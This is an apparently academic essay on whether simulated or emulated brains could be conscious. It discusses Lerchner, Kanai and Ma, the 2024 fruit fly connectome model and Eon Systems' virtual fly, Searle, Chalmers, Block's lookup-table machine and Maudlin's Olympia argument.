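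Lerchner's account of the mapmaker makes this response easier to defend. He says the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a little reader inside the brain. The organism doesn't choose how to divide up the world, because its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. If so, a physical process can sort continuous quantities into states that matter to a system, with no need for an outside interpreter. Lerchner thinks only a system with experience can do this in the relevant sense. But that is a claim about what produces experience, a kind of claim he said we could do without, and the analysis of computation no longer supports his conclusion by itself.

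According to *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lerchner has published a reply to two criticisms raised repeatedly, including in a post by Shelly Albaum. The original paper also answers several objections in advance, including that modern robots can send signals from sensors to motors through a neural network without any human-readable symbols. Lerchner replies that the network still runs on floating-point numbers, a finite set of codes for decimals that the designers built into the chip. He thinks an analogue chip would not help, because somebody would have to identify one of its physical states as a readout.

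Lerchner accepts part of Harnad's proposal, agreeing that sensors and limbs can enable a robot's symbols to refer to things outside it. But he rejects the idea that this gives the robot any experience of what the symbols mean, a mistake he calls the transduction fallacy. A weather model connected to live instruments does not become the atmosphere. This is a large concession, because many philosophers would say that a robot has intentionality if its states refer to things and guide its behaviour accordingly. Lerchner and the functionalist would then disagree mainly about phenomenal consciousness.

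### What makes a gate switch

Lerchner also argues from causation, distinguishing the effects of a symbol's vehicle, such as the voltage that carries it, from the effects of its content, which is what it stands for. In a computer simulating a brain in pain, a gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of the pain that the symbol represents. It would switch in the same way if the symbol stood for a share price or for nothing. But Lerchner thinks that when someone says "I am in pain", the pain itself must be able to cause the physical act of speaking. He concludes that pain must be something physical with effects of its own, and so can't be the content of a computation, because that content has no effects.

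Neurons also respond to voltages, not to what the voltages represent. A neuron near its threshold will fire whether the current comes from a burnt finger or an experimenter's electrode. If vehicle causation shows that there is no pain in the computer, it should show that there is none in the brain either.

Lerchner can answer that in a brain the physical events constitute the experience, so the experience has whatever effects they have. But a functionalist can say the same about the computer. Its pain would consist of voltages affecting one another in the right pattern, so the pain would cause whatever they cause. Lerchner denies that events in a chip could constitute pain, partly because a silicon replacement for a neuron would leave out the cell's metabolism. He may be right, but that doesn't follow from the distinction between vehicle and content, which applies to chips and neurons alike.

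He also argues that if running an algorithm on a chip did produce experience, the chip's material would already have to be capable of consciousness, whatever algorithm it ran, because only the material has causal powers. This overlooks that two chips made of the same material go through different physical events when they run different programs, because different gates open and different voltages rise. Similarly, a general anaesthetic changes what a patient's brain tissue does while leaving the tissue itself almost exactly the same.

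## What a simulation shares with the thing it simulates

The physical events in a chip running a brain model are very different from those in a brain. Charges move along etched wires instead of across cell membranes, and a single processor may update thousands of simulated neurons one after another. The chip still simulates the brain, so the two must have something in common. What they share determines which of the brain's other properties the chip could have.

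### What makes a process a simulation

Simulation is a relation between a running process, a target system, and a way of reading states of the process as states of the target. Let m_k be a machine's state after k steps and b_k the target's state at the corresponding moment. A reading R assigns a state of the target to each state of the machine, and the simulation is accurate over a run if R(m_k) is close to b_k at every step. A description may contain the same information, but it need not go through any steps.

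Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define what they call external simulation in much the same way. They point out that it is observer-relative, because R depends on the modellers' conventions and goals. Suppose a laptop starts with 20 and reduces it by a tenth at every step, giving 18, 16.2 and 14.58. A neuroscientist can read these numbers as the gap, in millivolts, between a model neuron's voltage and the level where it would settle. Someone else can read them as how many degrees warmer a cup of coffee is than the room, minute by minute. The same events in the laptop simulate a neuron on one reading and a cup of coffee on the other.

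The realisation premise requires that if a computer simulating a brain in pain is itself in pain, this is a fact about the machine, not about how people interpret it. For the same reason, the fact that people call a machine a simulation doesn't show that it feels nothing.

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which also mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of detail. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines emulation similarly, with the example of a program that recreates the instruction set and timing of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, closely enough to run the original software.

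A toy system from Kanai and Ma makes the difference exact. It holds two binary values, x and y, and receives a binary input u at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is x. If both values start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0, the system runs as follows:

| Step | x (output) | y | Input u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
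| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | |

A machine with two memory cells that follow the same two rules emulates this system. Another machine could simulate the system's outputs without emulating the system, by storing the correct output for every possible series of inputs. It would need more than a trillion entries to cover forty inputs. If an engineer changes y from 1 to 0 in the first machine at step 1, the output at step 2 will be 0 instead of 1, as it would be in the original. The engineer can't make this change in the second machine, because no part of it corresponds to y.

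In a 1989 paper on artificial life, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished simulations, which represent something symbolically, from realisations, which are material systems that perform the function themselves. Of the terms used so far, "replication" is the closest to his "realisation". Researchers had begun to write programs in which patterns reproduced and evolved, and some thought such programs could literally be alive. Pattee argued that a simulation of life does not become a realisation of life by becoming more lifelike.

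That is certainly true of flight. An airline's flight simulator may match a jet in every detail of the cockpit without flying, while a balsa-wood glider flies even though it hardly resembles a jet. But the same machine can simulate one thing and realise another, like the laptop that simulated a pocket calculator and also produced its sums. Pattee's contrast separates how well a model represents its target from what the model itself does, but we still have to work out, for each property, when a good enough model will also have it.

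### A fruit fly's brain in a computer

The most complete attempt so far to simulate an adult animal's brain from its wiring is for the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of 127,400 neurons from the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Other researchers had reconstructed the map from electron microscope images of a fly's brain. The map contains about 50 million synapses, and the model uses the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection.

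The map does not show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, so Shiu and colleagues inferred this from software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They assumed nearly everything else, including that every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. They took almost all the numbers from earlier studies and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV. With these values, a neuron at rest fires only if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The model leaves out the neurons' shapes, the direct electrical junctions between them, signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. No neuron in the model fires until the experimenters stimulate some of them.

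To test the model, Shiu and colleagues made its sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, but in only 1 simulation out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. The result therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on a large network with connections of roughly the right strengths.

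They then compared the model with living flies, genetically modified so that light would switch on chosen neurons. They tested 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region. In the model, 11 of these types made MN9 fire, and 10 of those 11 made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, 4 also did so. The model was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 percent. It would be much harder to get 10 of 11 "yes" predictions right by guessing.

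Some of the tests concerned facts that nobody knew beforehand. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons inhibited MN9, so Shiu and colleagues switched them on in real flies, which became less likely to extend the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution. A strong solution overcame the effect, as it had in the model. Another test involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Although both groups connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, only the first strongly excited it in the model, and recordings from living flies showed the same.

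Altogether, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experimental results, and 91 percent agreed. Without the test of 106 neuron types, in which most of the answers were "no", 84 percent agreed. Some of the results came from the group's earlier experiments, so not all of the 164 were predictions in the ordinary sense. Those experiments found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model got the response to sugar right for all ten and the effect on the proboscis right for eight.

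The model's failures show what the wiring map lacks. Activating Phantom neurons makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a second neuron that would otherwise suppress feeding. In the model, neurons are silent without input, so the second neuron is already inactive and inhibiting it changes nothing. The model was also wrong about Usnea neurons, which seem to rely on neuropeptides.

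The comparison is stronger evidence than a match in behaviour alone, because Shiu and colleagues intervened inside both systems. They switched particular neurons on or off in the model and in the fly, much as the engineer changed y in the toy system. This gives them good evidence that, for feeding and antennal grooming, the model copies part of the fly's causal organisation, at the level of which neurons drive which others. They claim less at a finer level, warning that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it may reproduce precise timing poorly.

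None of this bears directly on whether a fly, or the model, experiences sweetness, because every test measured the activity of neurons or the movement of a body part. People who think the model feels nothing would have expected the same 164 results as people who think it feels a little. Even those who believe that the right causal organisation is enough for experience have reasons to doubt that this model has it, since it can't learn or get hungry, and it does nothing without outside stimulation.

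### From a model brain to an "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 study, had joined Eon by then.

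Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The team had connected the 2024 brain model to an existing computer model of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, make particular sensory neurons in the brain model fire.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire as a result.
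3. A handful of output neurons set the fly's speed and direction, or start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into movements of the legs.

A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The team used only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. They also fed in signals from a model of the fly's visual system, but described these as "decorative" because they hardly influenced what the simulated fly did. They wrote that the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

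The team showed that a simple brain model can steer a ready-made body through a few actions. The technical account contains no measurement of how accurately the embodied fly behaves. The 91 percent figure matches the overall result of the 2024 study, whose model had no body. In an announcement quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure fits the test of 106 neuron types but not the study as a whole.

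The Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards brain emulation, objected that such a body could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The criticism seems fair about walking. Eon's account mentions a 2025 body model by Vaxenburg and colleagues that walked and flew realistically using trained controllers, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Carboncopies would want to compare the neurons' activity with that of a living fly, including when the fly is not performing a task. That requires activity recordings as well as a wiring map, ideally from the same animal. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a preliminary dataset of that kind for a larval zebrafish.

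A brain map also leaves out part of what controls the animal. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's whole nervous system. The map challenges the idea that behaviour is controlled centrally, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September another group released the connectome of a male fly, including the ventral nerve cord, which corresponds roughly to our spinal cord. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), puts its size at more than 166,000 neurons.

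Within days, hobbyists were posting videos in which this connectome appeared to play *Minecraft*, *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it. Most of the projects did not use the connectome for the whole path from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the gameplay. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had learned a single track and could not play others.

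People have also made opposite claims about what these flies experience. Andregg wrote in his announcement that nobody knows what the uploaded fly experiences. *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), on the French site Phonandroid, later quoted him as saying that the company believes the fly is conscious in a limited way. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The shortcomings he and Carboncopies identify are good evidence that nobody has yet emulated a whole fly brain. But even if someone did, and the emulation passed every internal test perfectly, we would still need to find out whether it tasted the sugar or only simulated tasting it.

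### Storms and calculators

In his 1980 paper, Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. Nobody thinks we could get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis, and he thought mental states were as likely as lactation and photosynthesis to depend on their particular biochemistry.

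A simulated storm makes nothing wet. Like the example of the brain's heat, this shows that running a model is not enough in general to reproduce the thing modelled, which fully answers the bare argument from brain description. Searle drew the stronger conclusion that people who take a simulation for the real thing always make the same mistake, whether they are thinking about pain, love, cognition, fires or rainstorms.

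A simulation sometimes has some of the capacities of the thing it simulates. When a laptop simulates a calculator, anyone can use its sums to check a bill. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", though no intentionality, and it is hard to see why the laptop would lack those capacities. Similarly, if the laptop simulates an old chess computer, circuit by circuit, and checkmates a man, he has lost a game of chess even though his opponent was a simulation.

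Searle could reply that these cases are easy because adding and playing chess are observer-relative. The simulation on the laptop adds or plays chess because people can treat its signals as numbers or moves, just as they did the original machine's. Having a toothache doesn't depend on how people treat any signals.

A simulation can share a property with its target that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, at least when it has the right connections to the outside world. Suppose a laptop simulates a thermostat, and an electrician connects it to the thermometer and boiler that the thermostat used. The boiler still produces the heat, and the laptop switches it on and off at the right moments, as the thermostat did. The room will stay at 20 degrees even if everyone forgets that the laptop is there.

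Searle also thought that people make an exception for minds because they are tacit dualists, who regard the mind as separable from any particular kind of matter. But regulating a room's temperature doesn't depend on a particular kind of matter either, and it is a purely physical process. Functionalists can think that minds are like this without believing in anything non-physical. They may be wrong about minds, but that wouldn't make them dualists in the ordinary sense.

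Others reply to Searle that the simulated storm does make simulated things wet. Kanai and Ma say that simulated water may play causal roles within the simulation, dissolving salt or making a virtual body float, sink or register cooling. They think it is a mistake to ask whether the computer is wet.

This reply is right to look for the pain inside the simulation. Unlike a storm, which drenches anyone who stands in it, a headache hurts only the person who has it. If a simulated brain had a headache, we wouldn't expect its programmer to feel it, so the absence of pain outside the simulation isn't evidence against pain inside it.

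But the reply gives "wet" a new meaning. The parts of memory that represent the water do have causal relations with the parts that represent a towel, but there is no liquid. If simulated pain were related to pain in the same way, there would be states that play some of pain's causal roles, but no one would be hurting. Defenders of the simulated mind need pain in the ordinary sense. They can say that pain differs from wetness because, if the simulation contains someone who hurts, that is already pain in the ordinary sense. That is true, but Searle disputes that the simulation contains any such person.

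### Organisational invariants

Chalmers's idea of an organisational invariant explains why simulated storms and simulated calculators differ. An organisational invariant is a property that stays the same in any system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern, whatever they are made of. We can test a property by imagining that every part of a system is replaced with one made of another material that responds to its new neighbours in the corresponding way. If the property could disappear while the whole pattern stayed the same, it is not an organisational invariant.

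Most properties fail this test. One of Chalmers's examples is flying: if we move an aeroplane from the sky to the ground without changing its internal organisation, it is no longer flying. The test gives the following results for some of the cases discussed so far:

| Property | What happens after the replacement | Organisational invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| A towel's wetness | The new parts affect one another as the water and fibres did, but there is no liquid. | No |
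| Digestion | The steps follow one another in the same pattern, but no food breaks down. | No |
| Addition | The digits and carries still depend on the inputs in the same way. | Yes |
| A neuron's voltage of −55 mV | Something else, such as a stored number, has the role that the voltage had. | No |
| The pattern of which neurons make which others fire | The new parts trigger one another in the same pattern. | Yes |

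The last two rows concern the same cells. When a computer simulates a neuron at −55 mV, it stores the number as a series of high and low voltages in its memory, none of which needs to be −55 mV. The simulation can still preserve the voltage's role, which is to make the neuron fire and affect certain others when it gets high enough. A brain has both kinds of property. It has a weight, a temperature and many voltages, and it also has a pattern of causes that something made of other materials might share.

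A more detailed simulation would not make wetness or digestion an organisational invariant. A program could track every molecule in a stomach without releasing any sugar into anyone's blood, because digestion requires acting on the food itself and changing particular substances into others. Pattee was therefore right that a simulation of some things never becomes the real thing, however lifelike it gets.

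The test applies only to systems that have the target's causal organisation, and a computer can simulate something without having that organisation. If a weather program divides the air into blocks ten kilometres wide, no part of the running program corresponds to a raindrop. The machine that stores a list of outputs has nothing that corresponds to y. An accurate simulation of a brain's behaviour might also lack the brain's organisation, and then it might have no mental states even if mental states are organisational invariants.

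Kanai and Ma put the idea into a formula. Let K(P) be the causal organisation of a physical system P, including how it would respond to interventions, and let Q be a property such as being in pain. If Q is an organisational invariant, there is a rule F such that

Q(P) = F(K(P)).

If Q depends only on K, two systems with the same K have the same Q, whether or not people call one a simulation of the other. Wetness doesn't depend only on K, because a wet towel and a dry machine could have the same K. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their result follows almost immediately from the definitions. The hard parts are showing that Q depends only on K, which they assume for the sake of argument, and finding out whether a given computer has the same K as a brain.

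The transfer premise depends on both points, and critics can reject either one. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, reject the idea that experience could be independent of its material, calling this idea "a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact". This description is fair, but it applies equally to their own view that only living, metabolising bodies have experiences.

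These examples do not settle which hypothesis is true. They show that a simulation sometimes has the properties of the thing it simulates, as with the calculator, and sometimes lacks them, as with the storm. Someone who already believes that minds depend on chemistry will compare them to storms and milk, while someone who believes that they depend on organisation will compare them to sums and thermostats.

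We can check whether two systems with the same organisation are both wet by touching them, but we have no such test for pain. Suppose a person with toothache and a machine had the same causal organisation and corresponding inputs and outputs. The machine would say that its tooth hurt whenever the person did, and it would avoid the same foods. Intervening on any of its parts would have the same effects as in the person. We normally learn about other people's pain from what they say and do, and all of that evidence would be the same for the machine whether or not it was in pain. Chalmers therefore uses a thought experiment, in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, to argue that experience is an organisational invariant.

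## What it takes to replicate a process and not only model it

Chalmers's thought experiment concerns machines that have the brain's causal organisation as well as its outputs, so we first need a test of whether a machine has that organisation. A complete copy of the brain would pass any such test, but the test may require much less than a complete copy.

Making a physical copy is different from replicating a property. A second calculator from the same factory is a physical copy of the first, at least down to the level of its chips, and it replicates the first one's sums. An abacus replicates the sums too, although it shares none of the materials. A physical copy can also lack a property of the original. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because being money depends on where the note came from. Maudlin (1989) suggests in *Computation and Consciousness* that something similar may be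 true of thoughts. If thinking about water requires a history of contact with water, a newly formed molecule-for-molecule replica of Maudlin's brain might be unable to think that ice is made of water. He would still expect it to have the same experiences as he does.

A critic who points out that a simulated brain is not biological has shown only that it is not a physical copy of a brain. The critic still has to show which of the brain's properties the simulation lacks.

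### Four relations between a machine and its target

Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that a machine can have to a target system, each more demanding than the one before:

| Relation | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone reads the machine's states as standing for the target's. | A laptop's stored numbers, read as a neuron's voltages |
| Implementation | Some grouping of the machine's physical states matches the states and transitions of a computation, for every input and disturbance that the computation covers. | Chalmers's clock and dial, with the states grouped to fit an automaton |
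| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the groups are real causal divisions of the machine. | A logic gate, with its voltages grouped into high and low |
| Duplication | The machine also has the target's material make-up, at a stated level of detail. | A second gate of the same design and materials |

One machine can have several of these relations to the same target. For example, a computer might externally simulate a brain and also realise its organisation. Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it takes intrinsic realisation, while external simulation is not enough and duplication is not necessary.

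The clock and dial show why they want more than implementation. Chalmers could count ticks 1, 4 and 7 of the clock as A, ticks 2, 5 and 8 as B, and ticks 3, 6 and 9 as C, and so match the system to an automaton that cycles through A, B and C. The transitions would be right at either position of the dial. But nothing in the system has to respond differently to an A tick than to a B tick, whereas a gate in a circuit responds differently to a high voltage from the previous gate than to a low one.

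Kanai and Ma turn this into conditions on how to divide a system's possible physical states into groups. Physical causes inside the system must move it from one group to the next, and disturbing the system must change the sequence of groups in a regular way. The groups must differ in their causal roles, regardless of how anyone labels or interprets them. Finally, the present group, the input and any disturbance must together determine the next group, which extends McLean's condition of causal closure to cover disturbances. In practice, we find out whether a division is real by disturbing the system and observing what happens.

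### One series of outputs from four machines

Their toy system with two binary values shows how much this adds to getting the outputs right. In symbols, its rules are

x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u,

where u is the input, x is the output, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the system starts at (0, 0) and receives the inputs 1, 0, 0. The table gives x and y at each step, first for an undisturbed run and then for two kinds of interference.

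| Step | Undisturbed | y set to 0 once, after step 1 | y held at 1 from step 1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Setting y to 0 changes the next output, as before. Holding y at 1 does not change that output, but it changes the one after it from 0 to 1.

Kanai and Ma compare four machines that all give the undisturbed outputs 0, 0, 1, 0. The most straightforward is a looping circuit with one memory cell for x and one for y. At every step it reads both cells and overwrites them according to the rules. Setting or holding the cell for y gives the results in the table.

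The unrolled circuit has no loops. It has a new pair of parts for every step, from x0 and y0 to x3 and y3. For example, x2 copies y1, and y2 is the XOR of x1 and the second input. Because no part is ever overwritten, the circuit can process only three inputs, but its outputs are right whatever those inputs are. Setting y1 to 0 has the same effect as setting y to 0 after step 1. Holding y at 1 is harder to copy because no single part plays the role of y throughout, so it requires fixing y1, y2 and y3 together.

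A table of input histories stores the right output for every series of up to three inputs, which takes 15 entries. Like the stored list described earlier, it has no part for y. A technician could still reproduce the effect of changing y by moving the machine to another entry. After the input 1, for example, moving it from the entry for "1" to the entry for "0" would make all later outputs match those the original system gives after y is set to 0. A defender might therefore say that the machine's place in the table serves as both x and y. But that place has no separate component for y, so the technician has to use the original system's rules to work out which entry matches the change.

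A recording simply plays 0, 0, 1, 0, whatever the inputs are. The four machines compare as follows:

| Machine | Output for inputs 1, 0, 0 | Output for other inputs | Response to disturbance inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping circuit | Right | Right | Right |
| Unrolled circuit | Right | Right, up to its fixed length | Right for single changes, but holding y means fixing several parts together |
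| Table of input histories | Right | Right, up to its fixed length | Nothing corresponds to y |
| Recording | Right | Often wrong | Nothing corresponds to y |

Kanai and Ma conclude that only the looping circuit realises the toy system's organisation. They use this conclusion to answer Adrien Doerig and colleagues' "unfolding argument" against theories that make consciousness depend on a system's causal structure, such as its loops. For a limited period, a network without loops can give the same outputs as a network with them, so no test of outputs could show that the loops matter. Kanai and Ma reply that the two networks are organised differently even though their outputs match.

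That is correct, but the difference is slight. Every change made to the looping circuit at a single step has an equivalent in the unrolled one. The only exception is holding a part fixed over several steps, which in the unrolled circuit means acting on several parts instead of one. It is hard to see why a pain should depend on whether one part lasts or several parts act in turn. Kanai and Ma say that their framework leaves this question open, and that theories which treat loops as essential will count the lasting part as relevant while others won't.

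The case against the table is stronger. Kanai and Ma earlier proposed identifying a system's states only by how its outputs would respond to all possible future inputs, which makes the table equivalent to the looping circuit. They now think this standard is too weak for consciousness, and an older thought experiment gives a good reason to think it is also too weak for intelligence.

### A table that holds a conversation

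In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. Programmers list all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

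The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types. Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that same conversation. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. The machine would, however, count as intelligent under the behavioural definition that Chalmers uses in his emulation argument.

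Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 50 turns, the list would branch 10^150 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block is attacking a definition, which a merely possible counterexample can refute. He also argues that the method isn't limited to typing. If a robot's eyes worked like film cameras, recording each frame as a grid of black and white dots, it could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

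One objection is that any intelligent machine's intelligence could be credited to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as we do even if our parents had a large part in producing it. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so the man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant.

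Another reply, *Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* (the subtitle of *Behaviorism and psychologism*), argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. For this to be true, what the machine would say must differ in some way from what a thinking person would say. One possible difference comes from the time limit, since the machine has nothing to say after an hour. Block points out that programmers could prepare a list for a test of any length, though each list would still run out eventually.

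Block admits that he can't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence needs, but Kanai and Ma's test at least identifies something the machine lacks. If Aunt Bertha came to believe that her nephew was a thief, that one change would affect her answers to thousands of questions. No part of the machine corresponds to any of her beliefs, so to get the same effect, a technician would have to work out her new answer to each question and rewrite the entries.

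### Olympia

A recording does even worse than a table, because its outputs don't depend on its inputs. We can fix this without changing what the recording does. Suppose we play the recording of the toy system's outputs with looping circuits on standby, each set to the state that the system should have reached at a particular step. A detector compares the inputs with 1, 0, 0. If the second input is 1, the detector stops the recording and starts the circuit set to (0, 1). The last two outputs are then correctly 1 and 1 instead of the recorded 1 and 0. The whole device now gives the right outputs for all inputs, but if the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the standby circuits never do anything.

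Maudlin uses a device of this kind to argue that consciousness cannot depend on computation alone. He constructs it as follows:

1. Take a machine, Klara, that runs a program which is supposed to be enough for some experience, such as a toothache. Its tape is a row of water troughs, and a full or empty trough stands for 1 or 0.
2. Put the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. If it returns to a trough, add another at the later place and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same amount of water.
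3. Replace Klara with an arm that moves from left to right, filling or emptying each trough exactly as Klara would have done.
4. Add a float to each trough, and fix it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. A latch holds the float until then.
5. Chain each float to another complete copy of Klara, set to the state that Klara would have reached at that step. A block of wood between its gears stops it from running.

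Maudlin calls the result Olympia. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water when the arm arrives, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and a copy of Klara takes over. Olympia therefore does what the program requires for every possible tape. But on the tape for the toothache, the arm moves along, filling and emptying troughs and releasing latches, while everything else stays still.

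He then argues that a computational theory of consciousness cannot accept all three of these claims:

- Any machine that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache.
- A machine can't have the toothache unless it carries out a non-trivial computation.
- Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

The first claim implies that Olympia has the toothache. The second implies that the arm by itself does not, since it moves the same way whatever the troughs contain. But the physical activity is the same with or without the copies of Klara, so the third claim implies that either Olympia and the arm by itself both have the toothache or neither does.

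Maudlin thinks the computationalist can't escape the argument by rejecting the third claim, and he supports this with smaller changes to the machine. Suppose a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each stopped copy, touching nothing, so that the copy would jam if it started. Olympia no longer follows the program for other tapes, so on the computational theory the toothache should vanish. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. The toothache should stop at the moment they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing else in the machine has changed. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) describes the consequence as switching consciousness on and off by connecting and disconnecting machinery that does nothing.

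A computationalist might deny that the activity is the same, because it would have gone differently in different circumstances. Maudlin responds by imagining a pinball machine with a few pins removed. If the ball never comes near where those pins were, it follows the same path for the same reasons, although a harder push would now send it somewhere else. He makes the same point about brains, where cutting a connection that carries no signal should leave the patient's experience unchanged.

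Maudlin's argument, unlike Searle's about water pipes, doesn't depend on troughs and hoses being the wrong material. He says he finds it no easier to understand how neurons give rise to a toothache than how water would. His argument doesn't rule out a conscious brain made of silicon or pipes, as long as its parts acted on one another as neurons do. He also allows that running a certain kind of program may be necessary for a mind, though it isn't enough.

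Intelligence may seem safer from the argument than toothache, since it partly depends on what someone would do in other circumstances. Maudlin replies that intelligence still shows in particular acts. We could build an Olympia whose arm carries out the steps of solving some problem. It would solve the problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the way, but with them in place it would write the same answer in the same way stupidly. This seems less damaging than the toothache case, because we are used to saying that a student who knows the method and a student who has memorised the answer write the same line for different reasons.

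### Whether idle machinery matters

Eric Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia computes. He argues that in a genuine computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water levels don't make the arm fill or empty anything. At most, they keep the floats still and so keep the copies of Klara out of action. If Barnes is right, Olympia doesn't run the program on the toothache tape, and someone who thinks running the program is enough for a toothache need not say that Olympia has a toothache. His requirement adds a condition to Maudlin's definition of running a program, which covers only how the machine would respond to each possible tape. The addition is reasonable, because we wouldn't normally say that a machine had worked out an answer from data that played no part in producing it. *Conscious Computations* also argues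 that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computing.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that consciousness depends on activity and argues that computing can depend on activity too. On his account, computing depends on how the intrinsic properties of the working material change. A machine can then run a program for some inputs without being able to run it for all of them, so it needs no extra structure for inputs that never arrive. Jamming or removing the idle machinery would not affect the computing that takes place.

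Klein also needs a reason why the moving arm doesn't run Klara's program by itself, and he offers one in a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*. He identifies a machine's basic operations by the places where someone can intervene in how it works. On this view, a machine that merely reproduces a series of changes prepared in advance belongs with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their values from an oracle. Olympia still computes, but not in the way a Turing machine does, so its behaviour doesn't count against a theory that requires the Turing machine's way of computing or something equivalent.

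Kanai and Ma's answer is closer to Barnes's. They require that any part which supports a counterfactual also helps to produce the system's present state. The looping circuit satisfies this, because it reads and rewrites the cell for y at every step. The part whose disturbance would have changed the output is already at work in the undisturbed run. Olympia's copies of Klara are not at work, so what they would have done doesn't count. (Kanai and Ma describe the *arm* as the idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm does all the work. Their point applies to the copies.)

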